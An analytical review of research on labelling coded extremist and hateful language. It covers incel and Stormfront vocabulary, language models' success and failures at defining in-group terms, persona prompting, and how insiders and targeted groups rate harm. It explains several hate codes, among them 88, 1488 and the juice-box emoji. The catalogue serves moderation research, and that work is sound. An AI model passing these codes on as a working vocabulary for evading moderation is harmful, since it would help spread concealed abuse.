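The team collected every public post on the two forums, Incels and Stormfront, up to November 2024, 19.4 million in all. Nearly all the words were ordinary, so a program first picked out likely coded words. For each year from 2018 to 2024, it placed users and words in a shared mathematical space, with users close to the words typical of them. It then divided each forum's users into five clusters and ranked the words by their closeness to the clusters' centres. The 3,050 highest-ranked words from each forum became candidates.

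This step excluded some coded terms before any scholar had seen a word. The program skipped words used by 20 or fewer people and dropped characters that aren't letters, so a coinage shared by a dozen friends could never become a candidate. Neither could the triple parentheses or the number 88, which white supremacists use for "Heil Hitler".

The scholars were two sociologists who specialise in the online rhetoric of these groups. They saw each candidate word with ten posts that contained it and had to decide whether it was in-group language. The instructions suggested asking whether seeing someone use the word in a neutral setting such as Twitter would make them more inclined to think that person belonged to the community. New coinages, ordinary words with a special meaning, words borrowed from elsewhere, and names of people who matter to the group could all qualify. The scholars were to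 include borderline words.

In a pilot, both scholars and one of the researchers labelled 300 words per forum. Cohen's kappa was 0.813 for Incels and 0.718 for Stormfront. A single scholar then labelled each full list, accepting 1,401 of the incel candidates and 399 of the Stormfront ones. Because nobody else labelled the full lists, unusual judgments by either scholar about what belonged on them could have gone unnoticed.

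People may have agreed about the Stormfront words as often as about the Incels words, even though kappa was lower for Stormfront. If the pilot words contained the same share of in-group language as the full lists (46% for Incels and 13% for Stormfront), chance agreement would be about 50% for Incels and 77% for Stormfront. The kappas would then correspond to actual agreement of about 91% and 94%. Kappa is lower for Stormfront because most of the agreement was about words that obviously weren't in-group language.

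### What the scholars' agreement covers

Outsiders are well placed to answer the question that the instructions put to the scholars. By the rules of probability, seeing a word makes it more likely that the writer is a member exactly when

P(word | member) > P(word | non-member)

In other words, members have to use it more often than other people do. A researcher could check that by counting words on the forum and elsewhere, without knowing what any of them mean. Members might even be worse judges of this, because their own vocabulary seems normal to them. The two young men who helped Frey and colleagues in Chicago had that difficulty at first.

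Both kappas measure agreement only on whether a word was in-group language, not on what it means. Two scholars can agree that a word marks a Stormfront user and still define it differently. They can also share a mistaken definition, particularly if they learned the word from the same literature. Members would probably help most with tone, such as whether a word that reads like despair is a running joke. Someone who has never joined in may not be able to tell that from ten posts.

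Members' testimony also has problems, especially with dogwhistles. Mendelsohn and colleagues list "sex-based rights" as a transphobic dogwhistle and take their explanation of it from a blog post by a critic of the phrase. Many people who use the phrase would say they mean it literally. Some may be concealing a hostile meaning and others not, but both would give the same answer. So neither the critics' agreement nor the speakers' denials can settle what a given person meant.

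Testimony should be more useful for a cryptolect, because members can less easily claim that a word has an innocent meaning. Researchers could collect some testimony without recruiting anyone by looking for threads in which members explain a word to newcomers, like the TikTok comments that VOX-Pol's researchers found. They would need to recheck any definition that contradicts those explanations, even if two scholars firmly agreed on it.

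### Why a project might still prefer scholars

A scholar has no loyalty to the forum and nothing to gain from making a slur sound harmless. An employer can also check a scholar's record. De Kock and colleagues hired scholars as research assistants at $37 an hour, under risk plans that covered mental health and personal safety. It would be hard to give an anonymous forum member the same protection, and harder still to verify what that person said about himself. Psychiatrists, the usual outside experts on self-harm, have similar advantages.

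Trained outsiders can also extend a list of terms. The Conversation's *Uncovering coded antisemitism online takes both human expertise and AI automation* (2026) describes a project at American University that started with 46 antisemitic terms from a glossary by the American Jewish Committee, an advocacy organisation. Researchers who had studied antisemitic tropes searched posts from several platforms and found 24 more. Not all the additions were obscure; they included "1488", which combines a 14-word white supremacist slogan with the number 88.

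The same team built software to look for more terms. It picks words that are frequent in a post but rare on the platform, then compares the words around them with those around known antisemitic terms. The software should be fairly good at finding new synonyms for old slurs, but not at finding codes that have moved into ordinary talk, as "goyslop" has.

### Definitions written by a model

If scholars can learn a cryptolect by reading posts, a language model may be able to as well. De Kock and colleagues had Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, define 300 words from each forum with four prompts, producing 2,400 definitions. The scholars then rated each one as accurate, partly correct or wrong. They saw the definitions of a word in random order, so they couldn't tell which prompt had produced which.

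For the incel words, 44.7% of the definitions were correct when the prompt said only that the word was in-group language from an online conversation. When the prompt also named the forum and included ten posts containing the word, 90.3% were correct. Adding ten posts worked much better than naming the forum alone, but adding a single post helped little. For the Stormfront words, one post helped a great deal, ten were hardly better than one, and no more than 73.5% of the definitions were correct.

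A success rate of 90% is impressive for a model with no experience of the forum, but it is somewhat inflated. The scholars judged definitions that Llama had already written, and accepting a plausible definition is easier than coming up with the same one independently. *IYKYK* reports no agreement figure for these ratings. The model also depended on insiders, because members had written the ten posts.

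Forum posts can also help in training, although less reliably. The team trained a smaller model to predict hidden words in about nine million posts from each forum, then to classify whether English-language radical content called for intervention. Training on the incel posts raised its F1 score from 64.6 to 68.1, but training on the Stormfront posts lowered it slightly to 63.8. In French, training on forum posts made little difference.

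Models did less well at the scholars' original task of deciding which candidates were in-group language. Llama 3.3 was the best of seven, with an F1 score of 80.0 for Incels and 64.4 for Stormfront. The higher incel score doesn't show that the model knew incel language better, because the incel list contained a much higher proportion of genuine terms. A program that accepted every candidate would score about 63 on the incel list and 23 on the Stormfront list. Many of the genuine incel terms were also easy to spot, as 570 of the 1,401 contained one of seven common building blocks such as *-cel* or *maxx*. The Stormfront score may also have been lowered by an error in the instructions on which the models' prompts were based, which gave "foids", an incel word for women, as an example of a term that the white supremacists had invented.

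### Why acronyms and symbols resist inference

Incel words are often compounds that a reader can work out from their parts. Someone who knows that *-cel* refers to an incel and sees "gymcel" in advice about exercise has most of what they need to understand it. Llama still got some of these compounds wrong, and in a few it took *-cel* to be related to excelling.

Context can show what an acronym does in a sentence, but the words it stands for are a convention, and a reader has to have seen them spelled out somewhere. One Stormfront post in the study ends with "KLASP", which stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle". Llama expanded it to "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount". This wrong answer has the right initials, mentions loyalty, and makes sense at the end of a message from somebody looking for a Klan group. Nine more posts ending in the same five letters wouldn't have ruled it out.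 The researchers suggest that extra posts helped so little on Stormfront because its users rely more on acronyms and symbols.

The posts may also lack the coded meaning. "Apache" is on the list because of a meme in which people mock transgender people by claiming to identify as an attack helicopter, but all ten posts the model received were about actual helicopters. A member, or a scholar who had seen the meme elsewhere, would know to look further.

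### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with 2026 models, but *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent models on a related task. Two trained annotators marked which of 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts contained coded expressions, harmful or not, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.852. The models were first given a prompt with four worked examples. Also describing 11 ways of hiding a meaning in the prompt raised the share of posts that GPT-5.4 got right from 78.5% to 84.3%, DeepSeek V4 from 79.8% to 82.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 82.2% to 83.2%.

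The table shows what share of the coded posts GPT-5.4 caught, for four of the 11 methods.

| How the writer hid the meaning | Posts | Without descriptions | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the spelling | 151 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Used a cipher with a fixed rule | 63 | 58.7% | 95.2% |
| Shortened it, for example to initials | 240 | 59.2% | 72.1% |
| Gave an existing word or sign a new meaning | 128 | 56.2% | 71.1% |

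Results improved most for ciphers, probably because a model that knows the rule can decode them. In "161", each digit stands for a letter's place in the alphabet, which gives "AFA". The model must still know that these are the initials of Anti-Fascist Action. Even with the descriptions, GPT-5.4 missed more than a quarter of the posts with shortened forms or reassigned signs. KLASP would have counted as a shortened form and the juice-box emoji as a reassigned sign. The descriptions also made GPT-5.4 more prone to false alarms when it had to identify the coded words themselves, and the share of its choices that were correct fell from 79% to 71%.

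Recent models do well on hate speech as a whole. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026) tested several against expert labels, and the best, Gemma 4 31B, reached an F1 score of 0.83. But the test covered all kinds of antisemitism, so a model could have scored well by catching the open abuse. In *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025), a model correctly interpreted invented slurs that combine a word for Muslims with an insult, but it missed the abusive use of "Abdul" that human annotators recognized, apparently because it treated the word as the name of the person addressed.

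How well a language model can explain a code depends on where it learned it. In 2023, Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3, an early large language model, for the hidden meanings of the dogwhistles in their glossary. It gave the right meaning in 8.5% of its answers when the prompt contained little more than the term, and in 54.3% when the prompt defined dogwhistles and asked what the term "secretly" meant. It did about twice as well on dogwhistles from mainstream politics as on those from the internet. One explanation the researchers offer is that GPT-3 had memorised articles that exposed the terms. If so, it had learned the codes from other outsiders and would be least helpful with codes journalists had not yet written about. *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024), a study of emerging dogwhistles, warns that models may also have seen the published glossaries in training, which would inflate their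 scores on tests built from those glossaries.

De Kock and colleagues attribute some of the gaps in the models' knowledge to developers' usual practice of filtering toxic text out of the training data. But this filtering is far from complete. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, examined a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open collection of training text, and estimate that the full collection contains hundreds of thousands of documents with extremist content or hate speech. So some of what extremists write still ends up in training data.

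Nikolaev and Mattheis's check of their sample is also a small test of whether models can replace an expert. Gemma 4 flagged documents as extremist, and a second model, GPT-4o mini, reviewed them. Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read 30 documents that both models had accepted. Ten contained extremist narratives or calls for violence, and another six were hate speech without them. The rest included news reports about extremists. Agreement between the two models was thus a poor substitute for one careful reader, although the prompts defined extremism so broadly that some of the errors are excusable. But Mattheis could not classify four of the texts without knowing more about the local context, because they came from political disputes outside Europe and the English-speaking world. Someone from those places might have been able to classify them quickly.

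### Models that answer as a group member

Some researchers have tried to get the insider's view from a language model through persona prompting. The prompt gives the model an identity, such as "a 25-year-old Caucasian male", and asks it to label a text as that person would. If this worked for coded language, a project could get the labels a neo-Nazi or gang member would give without recruiting one.

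Researchers disagree about how well language models given personas can simulate a group's judgments, even for ordinary text. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) cites 2024 studies by Beck and colleagues and by Hu and Collier as evidence that models can approximate a group's views without extra training. Its own hypothesis was only that personas would agree moderately with people. By contrast, *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) cites Sun and colleagues, who call the method "not yet an effective approach" to simulating subjective judgments, and Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, who warn that models can "misportray and flatten identity groups".

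The wording of the prompt is one complication. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) collected prompts from 47 earlier papers and found that they differed in how they assigned the role and how they conveyed the person's background. A project that tried only one wording wouldn't know how much that wording affected its labels.

The evidence also comes from tasks that need little inside knowledge. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) uses a dataset that Orlikowski and colleagues assembled in 2025 from five earlier ones. Each rating comes with the annotator's gender, age, race and education, so researchers can compare a persona's answers with those of the real group. The study's three tasks are rating how intimate a Twitter post is, how offensive a Reddit comment is and how polite a workplace email is. Even a perfect match with women's and men's ratings of office emails would not show that a model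 can interpret a coded term such as KLASP.

Demographic categories are also a poor stand-in for membership. The personas in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) include a 25-year-old African American man. That description roughly fits one of the Chicago insiders, but equally fits many men who have never been involved with a gang.

Even a persona that captures a group perfectly will often be wrong about individual members. Suppose 60 of 100 former forum members consider a post hostile and 40 consider it a joke. A model that gives the majority answer matches 60 of them, while a coin toss would match about 50. The majority answer is fine for a project that needs one gold label per post, but it doesn't help a project that needs to know who the 40 are and why they disagree. Inferring a person's view from the group's average is a mistake statisticians call the ecological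 fallacy.

More basically, a role adds no facts. If the model never learned what an acronym stands for, asking it to play a Klansman won't supply the expansion, and it will probably make one up. A role might still bring out knowledge that the model has but doesn't use. GPT-3 did better when the question included the word "secretly", which gave it no information about any particular dogwhistle. GPT-5.5 might likewise have classed the Chinese curse "4000+" as harmful if the prompt had asked it to read the term as the target would.

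In the two tasks that involved finding in-group language, De Kock and colleagues' fuller prompts gave the model the persona of an expert sociologist who worked on online extremist groups, rather than that of a member. F1 scores for classifying words were about 10 points higher than with the shortest prompt. But the fuller prompt also named the forum and gave examples of what to include, so the persona may have contributed nothing.

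To separate these effects, researchers could give one model the same words under four prompts: with no role, as a scholar, as a member, and as a member with ten forum posts to read. They would then need to compare the answers with labels from real members or former members. Nobody appears to have collected such labels for an extremist forum, so at least one project would have to recruit insiders before others could safely replace them.

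## Do insiders judge the same post more harshly or more leniently?

Two people can agree on what a coded post means and still disagree about how harmful it is. Two readers may both know that a juice-box emoji stands for Jews, but one may see a stupid joke and the other a threat. In most studies, annotators only rate how harmful a post is, so a gap between insiders and outsiders could come from what they know or from how strictly they judge, as in Chicago.

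Suppose both groups are equally strict. Anyone who recognises a hidden insult rates it 4 out of 5 for harm, and anyone who misses it gives the post 1.5. If 90% of insiders and 30% of outsiders recognise the insult, the average ratings are:

insiders: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 3.75

outsiders: 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 2.25

The insiders look much harsher only because they understood more. The same knowledge makes insiders look lenient when a post merely sounds hostile, like the Lil Durk lyric that outsiders in Chicago could have taken for a reference to a murder.

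Something similar seems to happen with cyberbullying. *You Don't Know How I Feel* (Kim, Razi and colleagues, 2021) compared labels from the people who had written the posts with labels from third parties. By Bhandari's summary, the third parties were more conservative about calling something bullying and less likely to pick up implicit references to it. At least part of the gap therefore came from third parties not recognising the bullying.

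### Stake, habit and loyalty

Targets have other reasons to give harsher ratings. They know how it feels to receive such a post and, like the Chicago insiders, have more to lose if a threat goes undetected.

Insiders have reasons to be lenient. Those who have read slurs every day for years may hardly notice them any more. They may also feel loyal to the people who write them, or fear that their labels will get old friends banned or arrested. But insiders aren't always more lenient. In tweets from their own community, the Chicago insiders flagged far more aggression than the students did.

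The effect of loyalty on judgments is easiest to isolate when everyone understands the posts. In *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*, Enock, Margetts and Bright (2025) showed American partisans comments that differed only in the name of the party attacked. In the first of five experiments, 161 Democrats and 155 Republicans read 24 abusive and 24 mildly critical comments below a news story, and flagged the ones they would normally report. The abuse was blunt, including calls for hanging and references to vermin. The other experiments covered vaccination, climate change and abortion as well as party politics. Across the five experiments, people were 17% to 63% more likely to flag abuse of their own side than of the other side.

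Nobody needed inside knowledge to understand these comments, so recognition can't explain the difference. But there were no neutral participants for comparison, so we can't tell whether people were strict about attacks on their own side, lenient about attacks on their opponents, or both.

### Ratings from targeted groups

*Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (Waseem, 2016), an early study, found that annotators who knew more about hate speech labelled fewer tweets racist or sexist. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled 6,909 tweets, and crowdworkers recruited without any selection then labelled the same tweets. The activists labelled 1.4% of the tweets racist and 13.1% sexist, while the crowdworkers, by majority vote, labelled 5.8% racist and 19.0% sexist.

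Agreement between the activists and the crowdworkers' majority was modest, with a kappa of 0.34. It rose to 0.70 on tweets where the crowdworkers were unanimous, so the crowdworkers' extra flags came largely from tweets they disagreed on. The activists could also skip a tweet when they were unsure, but the crowdworkers could not. Waseem chose the activists for their knowledge of hate speech, not because they were its targets. His result suggests that knowledge can make people more sparing with the label, but it offers little evidence about the effect of having a personal stake.

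In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured identity and belief separately. They asked 641 Americans, 13% of them Black and 85% white, how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five of the posts were anti-Black but contained no slurs or swearing, such as one asking why there is no white history month. Black participants rated these five posts slightly more offensive than white participants did, at 3.85 out of 5 compared with 3.59, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. A randomly chosen Black participant would have given a higher rating than a randomly chosen white participant about 58% of the time. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts.

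Racist beliefs, such as the denial that racial inequality exists, mattered much more than race. The more strongly participants endorsed these beliefs on a questionnaire, the less offensive (r = −0.51) and less racist (r = −0.57) they rated the posts. These beliefs account for about 26% of the variation in offensiveness ratings, and race for about 1%. Some of that gap is built in, because the posts expressed much the same beliefs as the questionnaire, and people rarely call their own opinions racist. Still, a project that recruited by race alone would have learned very little about how a given person would label these posts. Gender made about as much difference as race, with women giving higher ratings.

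In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. Racist beliefs again predicted lower ratings of anti-Black posts, and the raters' race made no significant difference.

Google researchers recruited raters by identity on a much larger scale. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues formed a pool of African American raters, a pool of LGBTQ raters and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments, which produced 382,500 ratings. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third LGBTQ people, and a third neither.

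The table shows the odds that the control raters applied a label, divided by the odds that the other pool did. A number below 1 means the control raters applied the label less often.

| Label | Control vs African American raters | Control vs LGBTQ raters |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.986 (not significant) | 0.957 |
| Identity attack | 0.942 | 0.905 |
| Insult | 1.066 | 0.930 |
| Profanity | 0.954 | 0.957 |
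| Threat | 0.714 | 0.820 |

Most of these differences are small. If LGBTQ raters labeled 20% of the comments as identity attacks, a ratio of 0.905 means that control raters would have labeled 18.5% that way. The gap is widest for threats, which people from a targeted group have the most reason to worry about missing, but threats were rare in these comments. If African American raters saw threats in 20 of every 1,000 comments, control raters would have seen them in about 14.

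The similar averages hide many disagreements that cancel out. On about 12% of the comments, the African American and control pools' average toxicity ratings were at least one point apart on a four-point scale, and the differences ran in both directions about equally. The same was true of the LGBTQ pool. One commenter sarcastically remarked that a suspect wasn't "brown enough" for people to call him a terrorist. All five control raters called this toxic, and none of the African American raters did. Another commenter complained that a news story had left out that the killer was black and the victims white, and added that he was just saying. All five African American raters called that toxic, and none of the control raters did. The African American raters apparently saw the first comment as a joke at the expense of racism and the second as an insinuation. They could have judged both comments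 this way without being stricter or more lenient in general.

Goyal and colleagues' recruitment may also have narrowed the gap. Candidates took a screening test with set answers and got an explanation for each wrong answer. The company that ran the test then picked the most accurate candidates. The test avoided ambiguous examples about the identity groups, but it still selected people who shared a standard for toxicity and coached them in it.

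### More groups, and no common direction

Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, studied many more groups. They used an existing dataset of nearly 136,000 hate speech labels from about 8,000 American crowdworkers, which records the age, gender, race, religion and sexuality of both the annotators and the people each post attacked. For 29 characteristics, they compared how people labeled hate against their own group with how everyone else labeled the same posts.

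They found significant differences for 16 of the 29. Group members saw more hate than other people in ten cases and less in six. To measure how lopsided the disagreements were, Giorgi and colleagues used this formula:

*I* = (times the group's label was higher − times it was lower) / (times it was higher + times it was lower)

The value of *I* depends only on labels where the two sides disagreed. In most cases it was between −0.25 and 0.25. At 0.25, the group's label is the higher one in 62.5% of disagreements. Giorgi and colleagues call the overall pattern a mild tendency to see more hate against one's own group. Differences were much larger among transgender people, older people and Mormons, though only 60 of the annotators were Mormon.

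Giorgi and colleagues call higher ratings overestimates, but only relative to other annotators. They point out that nobody had established which labels were correct, so a group that sees more hate against itself may be noticing something that others miss.

Giorgi and colleagues also found that teenagers and young adults generally saw less hate than middle-aged and older annotators did. They suggest that familiarity with the toxic language of social media may have desensitised the younger annotators, but the data don't include how much such language each person had read. Young people may instead understand the jokes better or have different standards.

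A later analysis of the same collection, *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), compared average hate scores on comments about people of colour. The average was 0.07 for white annotators and 0.03 for non-white annotators, a negligible difference given a standard deviation of about 2.3. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the statistical model that produces the scores also estimates how lenient each annotator is, and may have removed the difference between the two groups. "Non-white" also combines annotators from the group a comment targeted with annotators from groups it did not target.

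*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) found that outsiders were, overall, more likely than group members to call a post toxic. The researchers recruited 828 Americans to rate 6,822 posts about eight groups. Each post received three ratings from members of the group it discussed and three from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed about whether a post was toxic in 27.5% of cases. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than members did to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and lower ratings to posts about Asians. For Latinos, Mexicans and Muslims, the disagreements were more evenly balanced.

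Suvarna and colleagues distinguish "missed harm", which only members see, from "amplified harm", which only outsiders see. Comparing just the average ratings of the two groups could hide both when they cancel out, as they nearly did in Goyal and colleagues' study.

Black annotators gave slightly higher ratings than others in Sap and colleagues' first study, about the same toxicity ratings in Goyal and colleagues' study, and lower ones in Suvarna and colleagues' study. Differences in the questions may explain some of this. Sap and colleagues asked people for their own reactions, whereas Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic to the target group. Outsiders therefore had to guess how other people would feel, and a cautious person may guess high. The material also differed, as Goyal and colleagues used real news comments and Suvarna and colleagues used posts written by a language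 model, many with an artificial conversation around them.

These studies give no reason to expect that members of targeted groups will always judge a post more harshly. The studies also tested few posts that required knowledge of a code, and annotators from targeted groups mostly qualified by reporting their identity, without having to show relevant knowledge or experience.

### Does experience have to be brought to mind?

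*Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) tested whether such a box is enough. The researchers wrote 30 short posts that sound like ordinary opinions but borrow from hostile rhetoric, with no slurs or open threats. One reads, "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." These posts were closer to dogwhistles than those in most of the earlier studies. Ten were about immigration, ten mainly about religion and ten mainly about gender and sexuality.

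The researchers recruited 104 people in the United States and Canada. Half had a background that was supposed to give them relevant experience, and half did not. For the immigration posts, the first group were people who had moved to the country. For religion, they belonged to a minority faith, and for gender and sexuality, they were women, non-binary or not heterosexual. Each person labelled the ten posts on one theme, which gave 1,040 labels on a five-point scale of harm. They also rated from 1 to 5 how relevant each post felt to their identity or experience.

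People with the relevant background felt closer to the posts than the others did (an average of 3.38 compared with 2.97), but the two groups' harm ratings did not differ significantly (p = .61, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 61% of the time).

That doesn't establish that the two groups were equally strict. Going by the averages that Munir and colleagues report, people with the relevant background rated the posts about 0.13 points more harmful, but with only 52 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4 points. The recruitment criteria were also loose. Several posts were recognisably about Muslims, such as one about people who pray five times a day, but only six of the 12 people with a minority faith were Muslim. The other six, three Hindus and three Buddhists, still counted as having relevant experience of those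 posts. Similarly, immigrants from anywhere in the world counted as having relevant experience of the posts about immigration.

The second part of the experiment had a clearer effect. Before labelling, 60 of the 104 participants read a short story about a local dispute, then exchanged about five turns with a chatbot that asked how their own lives related to the story. The chatbot's instructions steered it towards categories such as race or class, but it never asked about them directly. A language model then turned each participant's answers into a first-person account of about 170 words, which stayed available during labelling. The other 44 went straight to the posts.

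| | With conversation | Without conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating (1–5) | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| Posts rated "clearly harmful" | 17.3% | 9.5% |
| Felt relevance (1–5) | 3.35 | 2.94 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.066 | 0.111 |
| Entropy of the labels (bits) | 2.05 | 1.88 |

Entropy measures how widely the labels for a post are spread over the five categories. If *p*ᵢ is the share of annotators who chose category *i*, it is

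*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Entropy is 0 when everybody chooses the same category and 2.32 when annotators split equally among all five. People who had the conversation gave higher ratings on average but agreed with one another less. Agreement (alpha) was very low in both groups, as expected for posts chosen to divide people. The fall in alpha came entirely from the posts on religion and gender, which only 12 people per group rated. On immigration, alpha was slightly higher after the conversation.

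Munir and colleagues conclude that experience affects labels only when something brings it to mind. They describe an annotator's social position as a state that the task can activate rather than a fixed attribute. They support this with the written reasons that annotators gave for their labels. In a sample of 240, annotators drew on their own experience, group membership or knowledge of how such arguments circulate in 51% of cases after the conversation, compared with 21% without it. Appeals to the literal wording alone fell from 41% to 13%. Harm ratings also rose more among people without the supposedly relevant background (by 0.40 points) than among those with it (by 0.28). People without that background often drew on experiences that the recruitment criteria had ignored, such as their class or where they grew up.

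The rival explanation is that participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. After spending several minutes telling a chatbot about his life and then seeing the result beside a set of dubious posts, a participant can easily guess that he is expected to find harm that relates to him. Munir and colleagues accept that this could also explain the higher harm ratings, taken alone. Their main argument against it is that the labels were also more spread out, whereas they would expect pressure towards one answer to bring people closer together. But if only some people sense the pressure and respond to it, the labels will also spread out.

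Some details favour each side. On the six posts purely about gender, the average harm rating barely changed (2.94 without the conversation and 2.88 with it), while entropy rose from 1.74 to 2.11. People evidently moved in both directions, which is hard to explain by a general wish to please. Some annotators also used their own background to argue that a post was harmless. But on the six posts purely about religion, the average rose from 2.53 to 3.33 and the spread stayed about the same. Before those posts, annotators were given a story about a bakery boycotted for celebrating a minority's religious holiday, which may have put them on the alert for prejudice whatever their own experience. Of the 12 people whose reasons the researchers analysed after a conversation, two ended all ten of their explanations with the same stock sentence, which looks more like compliance than reflection.

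Both explanations are probably partly right, and a better control group could help separate them. Some participants could have an equally long conversation about an unrelated part of their lives, and others could read the story without a conversation. The researchers could also mix in posts that nearly everyone considers harmless. If those ratings rose too, the conversation would have made people more suspicious without improving their understanding. Until someone runs such a test, a project that adds such a conversation should expect it to change the labels but can't assume it will make them more accurate.

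### Are speakers lenient?

All this evidence is about targets, or people in the same broad category as the targets. Nobody appears to have collected harm labels from current or former members of extremist groups, so the expectation that they would be lenient is untested.

Researchers have chosen people other than former extremists as annotators. *IYKYK* relied on scholars, and *Beyond Dataset Creation* (2024), which examines a dataset of radical online content, relied on two research engineers with training in linguistics. *Down the Rabbit Hole* (2023), a review of research on detecting extremism, lists self-described experts, activists, staff of an anti-discrimination organisation and crowdworkers among the annotators in earlier studies. Former extremists take part in research as interviewees instead. GNET (2020), a research network on extremism and technology, summarised interviews with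 ten Canadians who had belonged to violent racist skinhead groups. The interviewers asked how they had become involved and what part the internet had played.

The closest available evidence is indirect and mixed. Enock and colleagues found that partisans flagged less abuse when it was aimed at their opponents, which is how a loyal insider would behave. Sap and colleagues had 641 participants rate five harmless posts in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. They expected white raters to find the posts more offensive than Black raters did, but found no significant difference. This is a weak test of leniency, because not every Black participant speaks the dialect and the posts contained nothing to excuse.

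Former members may also judge posts differently from current ones. A man who has left a neo-Nazi group may still find its jokes funny, or he may see malice in all of them because he remembers what he meant when he told them. He may also label harshly to prove that he has changed. Researchers could ask former members and people who were never involved to explain each post and then rate its harm. Comparing only the ratings of people who gave the same explanation would show whether former members are more lenient about a meaning that both groups understood.

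## Do insiders agree with each other, and how should their labels be combined?

A group's average rating hides disagreements within it. If insiders mostly agree, a project can ask two or three of them and treat their answer as the community's. If they often disagree, the answer depends on which insiders the project happens to ask and how it combines their labels with everyone else's.

### Three slurs and 21 annotators

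Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, measured agreement among people who judged posts containing slurs against their own communities. (This is not the *IYKYK* in which scholars labelled extremist vocabulary.) The researchers picked 100 posts for each of three slurs, the n-word, the f-word (a slur for gay men) and the b-word, from about 12,000 they had gathered from X and existing hate speech datasets. Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators each chose one slur and labelled its 100 posts. Twenty-one people finished, and seven of them also gave interviews.

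Annotators answered seven questions about each post. They judged whether the slur expressed pride, camaraderie or neither if the author belonged to the community, whether it was derogatory, and whom it was aimed at. They also identified the context in which it appeared, such as a quotation, sarcasm or a discussion of the slur itself, and any second context. Finally, they said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech if the author were a member of the community, and whether they would want this if the author were an outsider.

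The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each question.

| | N-word | F-word | B-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of reclaimed use | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Derogatory or not | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Target | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Main context | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Second context (optional) | −0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Report if author is a member | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report if author is an outsider | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
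| Overall figure | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

The overall figures appear to be averages of the seven questions, so they combine the decision needed for filtering, whether to report a post, with finer points about context. Agreement on reporting was also low. By these figures, two randomly chosen annotators would have disagreed about reporting a member's post in roughly 30 to 40% of cases.

For posts containing the n-word, annotators wanted to report 24% if a Black person had written them and 54% if an outsider had, but their agreement (alpha) for outsiders was slightly below zero. That could happen if annotators followed different general rules, with some wanting to report nearly every use by an outsider and others hardly any, whatever the post said.

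Low agreement was to be expected because the researchers gave annotators no training, told them not to look anything up, and asked them to answer from their own experience. This approach, called descriptive annotation, also produced low agreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. Chance and colleagues conclude that community membership alone doesn't produce a reliable gold label, and their figures support this for descriptive annotation. The figures don't show that insiders disagree more than outsiders would, because no outsiders labelled the same posts.

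The sample is also small and unusual. Chance and colleagues recruited through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, which are networks for AI researchers, and they say their findings may not apply more widely. When describing recruitment, they report that nine people labelled the f-word and six labelled the b-word, but these numbers are reversed in their tables. The tables are probably right, since they contain 900 answers per question for the b-word and 600 for each of the other words.

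### Why the annotators split

Many disagreements came from posts that made little sense on their own. One post mocked people who "want a lemonade moment so bad". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé, another thought it was nonsense, and they gave it opposite labels. Some of the b-word posts were about actual dogs, and some of the f-word posts used the word in its British sense, to mean cigarettes. Annotators left about 12% of the b-word questions blank. One annotator was uncomfortable judging posts that also insulted groups the annotator didn't belong to.

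The interviews suggest that personal history also contributes to disagreement. A trans interviewee thought the f-word was for gay men to reclaim and that trans people were outsiders to it, although the study had recruited this interviewee as an insider under the category "LGBTQIA+". An interviewee who grew up in Nigeria had heard other slurs far more often than the n-word. Interviewees also said that older people mostly use the b-word as an insult, while younger people more often reclaim it. Seven interviews can show how such differences arise, but not how much of the disagreement those differences explain.

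### Comparison with an automated score

Chance and colleagues also compared the annotators with Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer. For each post, they took the share of annotators who would report it and subtracted Perspective's score for identity attacks. The table shows the average size of the gap, where 0 is a perfect match.

| | N-word | F-word | B-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the author is a member | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
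| If the author is an outsider | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Perspective gave every post containing the n-word a score of at least 0.40. The researchers conclude that it treats people who write such posts as outsiders and so suppresses Black users' speech. One of its large errors was on a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, which it scored 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would report it.

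The gap of 0.14 is small, but Perspective and the annotators may still have flagged different posts. If about half the annotators would report any use of the n-word by an outsider, a model that scored every post 0.5 would match their reporting rate almost perfectly without distinguishing between posts.

### What a written definition changes

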